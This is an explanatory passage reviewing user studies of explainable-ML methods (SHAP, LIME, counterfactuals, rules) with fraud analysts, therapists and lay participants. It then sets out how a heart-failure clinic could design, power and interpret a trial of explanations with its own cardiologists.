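*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2018 trial in which five anaesthesiologists used recorded data from operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. They did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than with neither. Nobody worked with the prediction alone, so the trial supports the system as a whole but gives no separate evidence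 for SHAP.

Two studies of fraud detection did include a score without an explanation. They used the same three analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but reached different conclusions.

### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 payments

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method for tree models, with three professional fraud analysts. At the retailer in the study, a random forest scores every payment for fraud risk, and analysts review the payments whose scores are too uncertain for an automatic decision.

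The experts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features, shown in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. Explanations from all three methods therefore looked the same on screen, which rules out the differences in format that complicate most studies of experts' preferences.

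The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent. Guessing would then be right about 50% of the time.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments refused | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
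| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

Seeing the model's score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest this happened because the reviewed payments all had scores near the decision threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Adding an explanation recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the analysts were still most accurate with the data alone.

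The gain over the score was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. The sample size was chosen to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain was less than nine points.

The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods at helping them decide faster. Its explanations may have been too repetitive to help. Across all payments, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, while SHAP used 89. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations.

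### Counting the loss in money

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. A retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from refusing a good order of the same value, and more from an error on a large order than on a small one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{\sum_i\bigl[R_i\,(\beta+\delta\lambda)+M_i\,\alpha\bigr]\,v_i}{\sum_i G_i\,(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

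Here *v* is the value of order *i*. *G* is 1 if the order is good, *R* is 1 if the analyst refuses a good order, and *M* is 1 if the analyst misses a fraud. Each is 0 otherwise. The other symbols describe the retailer's business:

- λ is the future business expected from a good customer, set at 3 times the current order.
- β is the probability that a refused customer gives up the purchase, set at 0.5.
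- δ is the probability that a refused customer never returns, set at 0.1.
- α is the cost of a missed fraud, 3 times the order. The paper lists it as −3 because it reduces revenue.

A good order for $100 is worth $400 to the retailer. Refusing it costs 0.5 × $100 for the purchase and 0.1 × $300 for the future business, or $80 in total. Missing a fraudulent order of the same size costs $300.

Suppose an analyst reviews four $100 orders, one of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 3 × $400 = $1,200.

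| Decision | Accuracy | Money lost | Share of possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all four, missing the fraud | 75% | $300 | 25% |
| Refuses the fraud and one good order | 75% | $80 | 6.7% |

Both analysts make one error and have the same accuracy, but one loses almost four times as much money as the other.

The fraud rate also affects the comparison. About 15% of the payments that the analysts normally review are fraudulent, not half. The next table shows the 2021 results recalculated for that rate, assuming that the analysts would catch the same share of frauds and refuse the same share of good payments, and that all orders have the same value.

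| What the analysts saw | Accuracy reported, half fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Money lost at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Nothing (approves every payment) | 50.0% | 85.0% | 13.2% |

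When half the payments were fraudulent, analysts were most accurate with the data alone. At the realistic rate of 15% fraud, they were more accurate with any of the three explanations, because they refused fewer good payments when they had one. Measured in money, the data alone, SHAP and LIME gave nearly the same result. Approving every payment would give the highest accuracy at the 15% rate but would catch no fraud.

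The recalculation is only a rough guide, because analysts may become less suspicious when fraud is rare. But it shows that the 2021 ranking depends on the sample and the measure as well as on the explanations.

### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen. They kept the fraud rate at 15%, used 500 payments for each condition and let the analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers counted an escalated payment as a correct decision that took an extra 600 seconds.

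The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random. The other listed details with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If a real explanation works because of its content, it should do better than both placebos.

| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
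|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

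TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for tree models that TreeExplainer computes. The analysts also had the payment data in every condition.

This time, the score saved analysts 28 seconds per payment and raised their accuracy by almost six percentage points, mainly because they refused fewer good orders. It did not measurably reduce the money lost, because they caught about the same share of frauds as before.

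None of the real explanations improved on the score. The differences in money lost, accuracy and escalation were not statistically significant, and the placebos did about as well as the real methods. LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss. With LIME, the analysts caught the same share of frauds as with random features and refused fewer good orders, yet lost more money. The extra loss therefore probably comes from the values of the orders they got wrong, which could easily be chance.

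The explanations increased the average time per payment by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and about 14 with TreeInterpreter, and both increases were statistically significant. Because the averages include the 600-second penalty for escalation, about six of TreeSHAP's 16 seconds come from analysts escalating 16 payments instead of 11. The rest is extra time they spent on the payments themselves. Most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations.

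The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from explanations. With 15% fraud, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, so the drop in frauds caught from 49.3% with the score alone to 38.4% with TreeSHAP amounts to about eight payments. But the catch rate was lower with all five explanations, real or placebo, than with the score alone, so a hidden benefit is less likely and possible harm is worth checking in a larger trial.

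The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order: first the data, then the score, then TreeSHAP and the other real explanations, and finally the placebos. Practice could therefore have made the later conditions look better. Practice cannot easily explain why the analysts slowed down when the explanations were introduced, but the novelty of the display could. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos, which would bias the comparison between TreeSHAP and random features against TreeSHAP.

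In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust those features. They also wanted the system to use the explanation to rearrange the screen and bring the relevant data forward. The explanation was a list of six features, and the analysts had to find the relevant data themselves, which may be one reason the explanation did not save time.

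### Therapists with mostly wrong advice

The fraud studies tested only feature attribution. *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether counterfactuals help experts notice wrong advice. The participants were seven therapists, with almost 13 years' experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation.

The participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored how far each patient could move and whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning the trunk. A neural network scored the same movements from joint positions recorded by a depth camera.

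In one condition, the participants saw the network's score and a SHAP explanation, a radar chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three most important features. In the other, they also saw text counterfactuals from DiCE. One stated how far two shoulder and elbow measurements would have to fall for the score to change from full to limited movement. Everyone used both displays, in random order, and gave a first assessment before seeing the advice.

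Each condition had eight cases, and the advice was wrong in five of them. The table shows how far participants' F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, dropped from their first assessments to those they made after seeing wrong advice.

| Participants | Loss with SHAP | Loss with SHAP and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Lay people | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Wrong advice misled both groups, but less when they also saw counterfactuals. Lee and Chew attribute this to the extra thought that counterfactuals require. A SHAP chart gives reasons that support the advice, whereas a counterfactual makes the reader consider a different answer.

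The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. This figure combines therapists with lay people and represents 29 fewer wrong decisions among 136. The therapists made 5 fewer among 56, which the paper gives as 8%, and this result was significant only at the 10% level. The lay people made 24 fewer among 80. The 21% figure also covers all wrong decisions, including those in which participants rejected correct advice.

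The result is less favourable when the two kinds of error are counted separately. With counterfactuals, the therapists accepted wrong advice 11 fewer times in 35 decisions (31%), but rejected right advice six more times in 21 decisions (29%). Because these proportions are similar, the counterfactuals may have made the therapists more sceptical without helping them much to tell good advice from bad.

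General scepticism helps when most of the advice is wrong, as it was in this experiment. If the same proportions held for a model that is right 80% of the time, the therapists would accept about six fewer errors per 100 cases but reject good advice about 23 more times. The experiment's counts are too small for a reliable forecast, and one result suggests otherwise. When the advice was right, the therapists who saw counterfactuals improved on their first assessments. It is therefore unclear whether counterfactuals would help with a model that is usually right.

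The study also had no condition that showed the score without an explanation, so its results do not show whether SHAP, or SHAP plus counterfactuals, is better than the score alone. Counterfactuals always appeared with SHAP, so the results also do not show how counterfactuals work on their own.

The therapists needed 70 seconds per case with the counterfactuals and 49 without them. Therapists and lay people together rated the SHAP display as more useful, less tiring and less frustrating than the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals' text format may partly explain these results. Lee and Chew cite research by Naiseh and colleagues in which clinicians understood counterfactuals better when they came with graphics.

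### Four kinds of explanation for loan decisions

Neither the fraud studies nor the therapists' experiment tested anchors or other rules. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) included them, but with 288 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about loans.

The participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications after practising on eight others. Some had no advice, and some saw a random forest's prediction with its confidence and its accuracy on test data. Four further groups also saw an explanation:

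- the three most similar past applications, with the model's prediction for each
- a SHAP bar chart
- an anchor, with its precision and coverage
- three counterfactuals from DiCE

Cau and Spano expected SHAP to give the highest accuracy, but it did not. They had decided in advance to accept only results with a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value was 0.035 for SHAP and 0.015 for counterfactuals, and the estimated effects were similar. The study therefore gives no reliable evidence that either one improved accuracy overall, although Cau and Spano write in the abstract that counterfactuals did.

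A later analysis compared the effect of counterfactuals when the advice was right and when it was wrong. If wrong advice is the baseline in the statistical model, as the estimates suggest, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the advice was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. This would be better than the pattern among the therapists, because the participants would have rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. However, Cau and Spano had not planned this test, so the result needs confirmation in a new experiment.

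Counterfactuals and similar applications were both shown as tables of three applications with the differences highlighted, but the similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance. So if the benefit of counterfactuals is real, it probably comes more from their content than from their layout. Although counterfactuals looked the most promising for accuracy, participants found them harder to understand than SHAP.

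The model's displayed confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, the odds that participants would follow the advice were about 3.4 times as high. In the two cases where the model gave wrong advice with high confidence, 73% and 85% of participants followed it. In one case where it gave correct advice with low confidence, only 44% did. Developers who test explanations alongside the model's confidence need to keep the confidence the same in every condition, or its effect may hide the explanation's effect.

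### Reading rules and remembering them

People may use rules poorly because they misunderstand or forget them. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, separated these possibilities in an online study with 340 participants. The explanations were surrogates for a whole neural network. One group saw a small decision tree, a second saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw a mixture of the two. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, so neither was more faithful overall.

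The participants first predicted the network's output for low- and high-quality wines or for edible and poisonous mushrooms. In some trials they could see the explanation on screen, and in others they had to rely on memory.

| Task | Rules on screen | Rules from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 74.8% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Mushrooms | 78.7% correct | 63.9% correct |

Accuracy with the linear weights did not differs significantly between the two situations. Rules are harder to remember because they contain exact thresholds and a sequence of conditions, whereas a reader can easily remember that one feature matters a lot and another matters little. A hospital that teaches doctors a model's rules in training but doesn't show them on screen afterwards may therefore lose most of the rules' benefit.

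The better format also depended on the data. When participants worked from memory, they did better with weights on the wine data, where the features have fairly simple, additive effects. When the explanation was on screen, they did better with rules on the mushroom data, where the effects are less linear. The invented heart-failure model is more like the mushroom data, because creatinine matters only if NT-proBNP is high, so rules should suit it better.

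In a second task, the participants changed one feature to obtain the opposite output. A counterfactual explanation supplies such a change, but here they had to find it themselves. On the wine data, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. The surrogate tree was part of the problem. People who read a rule tend to move a value just past its threshold, which does not change the network's output if the tree puts the threshold in the wrong place. LORE's counterfactual rules had a similar weakness.

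The study measures how well participants understand the network, not the quality of their decisions. A participant who correctly predicts the network's output gets full marks even if the network is wrong about the mushroom. A doctor has to judge whether the advice is right for the patient, and knowing the model's rules is only part of that.

### Confidence without better decisions

Experts' confidence is not a reliable sign that explanations help, because explanations can raise it without improving decisions. In the second fraud study, the analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Adding a real explanation raised the share by more than ten further percentage points but did not improve their decisions.

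Practice could explain part of this rise, but not all of it, because the placebos came last and the analysts' confidence with them fell back to about its level with the score. The analysts also rated the available information as worse than when they had only the data, even though they now had the score as well. They clearly noticed that the placebos were useless, but they did not escalate more payments or lose measurably more money. A hospital that judged an explanation by its doctors' confidence could therefore pay for one that affects their confidence without changing their decisions.

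The stroke experiment had a similar gap. Participants rated how far they could trust the system at about 74 out of 100 with SHAP alone and 45 with counterfactuals. The advice was right in three of the eight cases (37.5%) under both conditions. If the trust scores are comparable to an accuracy estimate, the counterfactual display, though less popular, gave participants a more realistic view of the system. But it may also have lowered their trust because it was confusing, in which case they would have trusted an accurate model too little.

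People can also become confident by reading too much into a correct explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025), 200 online participants judged statements about explanations of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. For each explanation, one statement concerned information it contained and another concerned information it did not contain. The right answer for the second was that it could not be judged from the explanation.

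The researchers tested feature importance, counterfactuals, a picture of the decision boundary and a display of the model's structure. The two explanations that participants understood best, feature importance and the decision boundary, also led them to draw more unsupported conclusions than the other two did. Participants who recognized that a conclusion was unsupported were less confident than those who accepted it.

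A reader who learns that an NT-proBNP of 1,800 would cancel the invented patient's alert might wrongly conclude that NT-proBNP affects the model's output more than creatinine does. All the explanations in this experiment were faithful to their models, so better fidelity would not have prevented such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations that cover what it leaves out.

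### From lay participants to experts

Some of these findings probably apply to experts too. Doctors and fraud analysts remember arbitrary thresholds no better than other people do, so they should also find rules easier to use when they can see them on screen. Medical training also does not teach what a SHAP value leaves out. In the heart-failure interviews, nine of 15 professionals thought they could learn something about the prediction's accuracy from the SHAP chart, which is the kind of unsupported conclusion that Xuan and colleagues studied.

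Experts may be more prone than lay people to some misreadings because they can think of a medical explanation for almost any feature's effect. For example, a cardiologist who sees that sodium lowered a risk score may connect it with fluid balance and treatment, and then find the explanation more convincing than it should be. None of these experiments tested this directly.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to experts. In the stroke experiment, wrong advice with SHAP lowered the lay people's F1 scores by more than twice as many points as the therapists', and wrong advice with counterfactuals lowered them by five times as many. A therapist who has already judged the movement has a reason to disagree with the network, whereas someone who knows little about loans has little besides the advice to rely on. This may also explain why so many participants followed wrong advice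 that was given with high confidence.

Which group gained more from the counterfactuals is unclear. They reduced the loss from wrong advice by 5.8 F1 points for therapists and 4.0 for lay people, but prevented a larger share of wrong decisions among lay people. The first comparison measures the change from each person's own assessment and covers only wrong advice, whereas the second compares all final decisions under the two displays. With seven therapists, one more participant could change either result.

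Rawshan and colleagues also excluded about 300 people who failed a comprehension test, almost as many as they kept, so their results describe people who understood the display after a tutorial. A hospital could not exclude that large a share of its doctors. It would need to train them or accept that some will misread the rules.

Lay participants also spend less than an hour with a system, while experts may use one for years and find out what happened to many of their cases. The fraud analysts said this feedback was an important difference between the experiment and their normal work. With feedback, they might learn which explanations signal a bad score, or stop reading the explanations altogether. Neither the fraud studies nor the stroke experiment lasted long enough to show which.

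## Choosing candidate methods and testing them with one's own experts

The results of the fraud and stroke experiments may not hold for a heart-failure clinic with different data, a different error rate and less time per case. But the clinic's developers can use similar designs to run a trial with their own cardiologists. Before the trial, they shortlist methods that suit the cardiologists' task and drop any that fail technical checks. Afterward, they decide what to show the users, train them and monitor the system.

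### Starting from the expert's task

The developers first write down what the expert does with the advice and how much time she has. For a cardiologist, the task could be "decide within two minutes whether to call the patient today", because a trial can measure both the decision and the time. A goal like "help the cardiologist understand the model" is too vague to test. The table matches five common tasks with suitable methods.

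| Task | The expert's question | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the advice | Which values produced this score? | SHAP, or LIME where SHAP is too slow |
| Override the advice | Would the output change if this doubtful value were different? | Counterfactuals, with the conditions under which they hold |
| Act on the advice | What would help this patient? | None of these methods |
| Justify the decision | Which conditions were enough for this output? | An anchor or another short rule |
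| Audit the model | How does the model behave across all cases? | Rules for the whole model, with agreement for each output |

The third row has no candidate because all these methods describe the model, not the disease.

The time limit rules out more methods. In the second fraud study, TreeSHAP slowed the analysts so much that a team would review almost a quarter fewer payments than with the score alone. A method that takes longer to read may still be worth having if experts open it only for doubtful cases.

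The shortlist for the invented patient's cardiologist could be SHAP and counterfactuals. LIME adds little if the clinic's model is a random forest, because TreeExplainer can compute SHAP values for it. Whoever approves the system for the clinic needs rules for the whole model, but the cardiologist doesn't need them for each alert.

A model that people can read directly should also be a candidate. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a working group that the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, set up with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The group compared three models of heart attack risk, using synthetic patient records. The neural network was the hardest to interpret and also ranked patients worst, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.90 for logistic regression and 0.96 for a random forest. AUC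 is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen high-risk patient a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk one. The regulators favoured simpler models when they perform comparably. On these figures, the developers could have dropped the network before trying to explain it.

### What clinicians, regulators and the law require

The regulators wanted global explanations so that they could check whether the most influential features made clinical sense. They also asked which groups of patients the model served worst. They had little interest in explanations of single cases, as long as clinicians could use them safely. The clinicians cared about overall performance and regulatory approval. They also wanted a short briefing on the data and clinical knowledge behind the model before they first used it.

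The data scientists considered the LIME charts simple, but the clinicians found them hard to interpret and too slow for a busy clinic. The first counterfactual display showed the decision paths of every tree in the forest, and the group found it overwhelming. A simplified bar chart was easier to read, but it still took time and included changes to age and medical history. Developers are therefore poor judges of what experts will find readable, so they should show the experts early drafts.

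The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems without prescribing an explanation method. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *Article 86* (European Commission) gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, so it does not extend to a heart-failure alert that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed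 Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives creditworthiness checks as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of a regulated product. The regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right to an explanation before December 2027. Systems already in use on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

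### Scoring methods on paper

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn requirements like these into a ranking. The paper applies it to a bank's card-fraud system that blocks suspicious payments automatically or sends them to an analyst, using a representative profile of such a system, not a real deployment.

Each method gets a score from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as auditability, comprehensibility and fidelity. Weighted sums of these scores give a value for compliance (*C*), users (*U*) and developers (*D*). Because the system can act without human approval, Mestre and colleagues raise the compliance value by 15% and the user value by 10%, up to a maximum of 5. They then calculate

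$$\text{utility}=0.4\,C+0.4\,U+0.2\,D,\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{1}{\text{efficiency}}$$

and rank the methods by utility divided by cost. Prototypes, in the table, are similar past transactions.

| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Utility | Utility divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 11.5 |
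| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 10.8 |
| Prototypes | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 10.7 |
| Rules for the whole model | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 7.8 |

Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every transaction. They would add counterfactuals for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, and extract rules once a week for compliance documents.

The ranking depends heavily on SHAP's efficiency score. Before the division by cost, all five methods have a utility between 3.52 and 3.90, and rules come first. After the division, SHAP leads because its efficiency score is 4, while counterfactuals, LIME and prototypes have 3. If SHAP also had 3, it would tie with counterfactuals.

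For expert users, the compliance and developer values matter less, and SHAP ranks only fourth on the user value. But the user value is also doubtful. It rests partly on comprehensibility scores of 5 for counterfactuals and 3 for SHAP, whereas the nurses and physicians in Brown and colleagues' study said they understood feature attribution slightly better than counterfactuals. Mestre and colleagues took their scores from the literature and expert judgement, without testing any users. They also acknowledge that their single user value covers both fraud analysts and customer service agents, who need different explanations.

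The framework gave much the same recommendation for a system that predicts which employees will leave, and Mestre and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that the framework generalises. The evidence is weak because both applications used the same formulas and largely the same property scores.

This kind of scoring can still eliminate methods that break a fixed limit. The fraud system has 200 milliseconds per transaction, which is enough for SHAP, at under 50 milliseconds, but not for extracting a new set of rules. Scoring also makes the developers write down whose needs they put first. They can vary the weights and keep any method that ranks well under several plausible sets of weights. The scores cannot show whether analysts catch more fraud with SHAP than without it, and Mestre and colleagues themselves call for user studies.

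### Pass marks before any expert sees an explanation

The shortlisted methods then go through the four technical checks: a new random seed, small changes to the case, retraining and a known model. The developers should set the pass marks before they see any results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever their favourite method achieves. Most of these measures have no agreed standards, so the marks below are only starting points.

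| Method | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| SHAP | The bars add up to the score on the screen. The top three features stay the same in 90% of cases when values move within measurement error and the output does not change. |
| LIME | R-squared is at least 0.9, and ten runs give the same top three features. |
| Counterfactuals | Every one is valid and free of impossible values. At least 90% remain valid after retraining. |
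| Anchors | Precision is at least 0.95 among the clinic's own patients, and coverage is at least 5%. |
| Rules for the whole model | Agreement is at least 90% on alerts and at least 90% on other cases. |

The acceptable rate of misleading explanations depends on how often experts will see the explanations. If a clinic handles 40 alerts a day and 5% of the explanations are misleading, its doctors see two misleading ones a day on average. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are misleading, the developers need to test 59 randomly chosen cases and find no misleading explanations. To show that fewer than 1% are misleading, they need 299 such cases.

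If a method passes, the developers should then show its display to three to five experts who will not take part in the trial and ask them questions with known answers. For the invented patient, they could ask whether the alert would disappear if the sodium were 130, or whether the chart shows how often the model is right. The answer to both is no. If most of the experts get such questions wrong, the display needs more work, because a trial would mainly measure confusion about the display.

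### The arms of the trial

Each arm of the trial shows the experts a different amount of information, and each comparison between arms answers a different question.

| What the expert sees | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | – | This is the baseline |
| Data and score | Data only | The effect of the advice |
| Data, score and SHAP | Data and score | The effect of adding SHAP |
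| Data, score and counterfactuals | Data and score | The effect of adding counterfactuals |
| Data, score and a placebo | Each real explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

A good placebo for SHAP is the patient's own SHAP chart with the bars shuffled among the features. It looks genuine, and the bars still add up to the score. All arms of the study should use past cases, so that no patient's care depends on a false explanation.

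A pilot by Alattal and colleagues shows why the score-only arm is necessary. Eight clinicians assessed ten patients, first on their own and then with the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. They changed their diagnoses to match the network's in five of the six cases where they had disagreed with it. Their accuracy rose overall, but in one case they adopted the network's wrong diagnosis. All eight said the explanations made them more confident. No clinician saw the prediction without an explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

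Where possible, the explanations should share a visual format and cover the same number of features. The model's confidence should appear in every arm that shows the score, or in none of them. The developers can divide the cases into five blocks and have every expert work through each block once, in a different arm each time, so that nobody sees the same patient twice. The pairing of blocks with arms should vary between experts so that every block appears in every arm. A random order of arms keeps practice and fatigue from favouring one method.

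If experts record their own judgement before they see the advice, as they did in the pilot, the developers can count how often the advice changes an expert's mind. This step also makes experts think about the case first, which may make them less likely to follow wrong advice. The trial should include this step only if the live system will require it too.

The main outcome is the share of wrong advice that experts accept. The developers should report it alongside the share of right advice that experts reject, the time per decision and the total harm from the errors. To calculate that total, the cardiologists need to agree in advance how to weigh the errors, for example how many unnecessary calls are as bad as one missed deterioration. The developers should also count false alarms and missed alerts separately. If the live system only shows alerts, experts receive no advice when it misses one,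 so the trial can test their response to wrong advice only with false alarms.

The records must also show reliably whether the advice was right. The regulators in the MHRA group pointed out that some patients recorded as low-risk might have had a heart attack after data collection ended. Cases with a short follow-up are therefore unsuitable for the trial.

### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose experts accept 40% of wrong advice when they see only the score, and the developers hope an explanation will reduce this to 25%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of this size (the power of the trial) at the 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of wrong-advice decisions in each arm:

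$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.1875)}{0.15^2}\approx 149$$

This assumes that all decisions are independent. In practice, a trusting expert accepts a lot of wrong advice and a sceptical one accepts little, so a second decision from the same person adds less information than a decision from someone new. If each expert judges *m* wrong-advice cases and the correlation between her decisions is ρ, the required number grows by the factor

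$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+19\times 0.05=1.95$$

for 20 cases per expert and a correlation of 0.05. The trial then needs about 291 decisions per arm, or 15 experts. The table shows how quickly the number rises for smaller effects.

| Accepted wrong advice falls from 40% to | Decisions per arm if independent | Decisions per arm with the correlation | Experts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 153 | 8 |
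| 25% | 149 | 291 | 15 |
| 30% | 353 | 689 | 35 |

Giving each expert 40 wrong-advice cases instead of 20 doubles their work but reduces the number of experts the trial needs per arm only from 15 to 11.

These figures assume that different experts work in each arm. If every expert works in every arm, as in the block design, differences in general scepticism largely cancel out. About eight experts with 20 wrong-advice cases per arm could then be enough, if the explanation affects them all similarly. A department may be able to find eight cardiologists, but the result would be weak evidence about cardiologists elsewhere.

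If all the experts judge the same few cases, one unusual patient can sway the result. The trial should therefore use many different cases, and the analysis should account for differences between cases as well as between experts.

Each extra comparison raises the risk of a false positive. If the developers compare SHAP, counterfactuals and the placebo with the score alone, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one useless display appears to work can reach about 14%. To limit this risk, they can name one main comparison in advance, or divide the 5% threshold by three, which raises the basic requirement from 149 to 199 decisions.

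Many clinics cannot run a trial of this size. With five experts per arm and 20 wrong-advice cases each, an observed fall from 40% to 25% would have a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 3 percentage points. The developers could not conclude either that the explanation works or that it makes no difference. They would do better to run the trial jointly with other clinics, or to test only comprehension and make no claims about decisions.

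### What extra wrong advice distorts

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, getting 149 decisions on wrong advice takes about 1,490 ordinary cases per arm, even without the correction for correlation. An expert would have to judge 200 cases in each arm to see 20 with wrong advice. The developers therefore need to include wrong advice more often than it occurs in practice. If the advice is wrong in one case out of three, an expert sees 20 wrong ones in 60 cases.

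The relevant error rate is the rate among the cases experts see. In the profile used by Mestre and colleagues, 71% of the payments the model flags are fraudulent and 29% are legitimate. At that rate, about 514 flagged payments would contain 149 pieces of wrong advice, so a trial limited to flagged payments needs little or no oversampling.

Oversampling cases with wrong advice favours explanations that make experts more sceptical in general. In this invented example, an explanation leads experts to accept wrong advice less often but doubles the share of correct advice they reject.

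| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 25% |
| Right advice rejected | 5% | 10% |
| Errors per 100 cases if half the advice is wrong | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Errors per 100 cases if a tenth of the advice is wrong | 8.5 | 11.5 |

With these rates, the explanation reduces errors only if more than a quarter of the advice is wrong, so it would reduce them in a trial where half the advice is wrong but increase them in a clinic where a tenth is. At a 10% error rate, it is still worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The developers should therefore recalculate every result using the model's real error rate and the agreed harm of each kind of mistake.

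The trial also needs enough cases in which the advice is right. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in how often experts reject right advice takes about 432 decisions on such cases per arm, before the correction for correlation, so a trial planned only around wrong advice could easily miss this harm.

Recalculation cannot correct for experts who behave differently because they have noticed how often the advice is wrong. They are less likely to notice if they get no feedback during the trial. The developers can also check whether the experts reject more correct advice in the second half of the trial than in the first. If so, the trial probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

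The test cases the model gets wrong should also be a random sample of its real mistakes, because obvious mistakes would make the experts look more careful than they are. In the MHRA group's pilot, the network was right about four of the five patients it classed as high-risk, but on the full data only 43% of its high-risk predictions were right. The clinicians therefore saw a much more reliable network than they would have in practice.

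### Deciding what to show

If showing the score alone does not improve the experts' decisions, the developers should work on the model or its threshold before adding any explanation. If the score helps but no explanation improves decisions further, the simplest choice is to show only the score. The program can still compute explanations in the background for audits.

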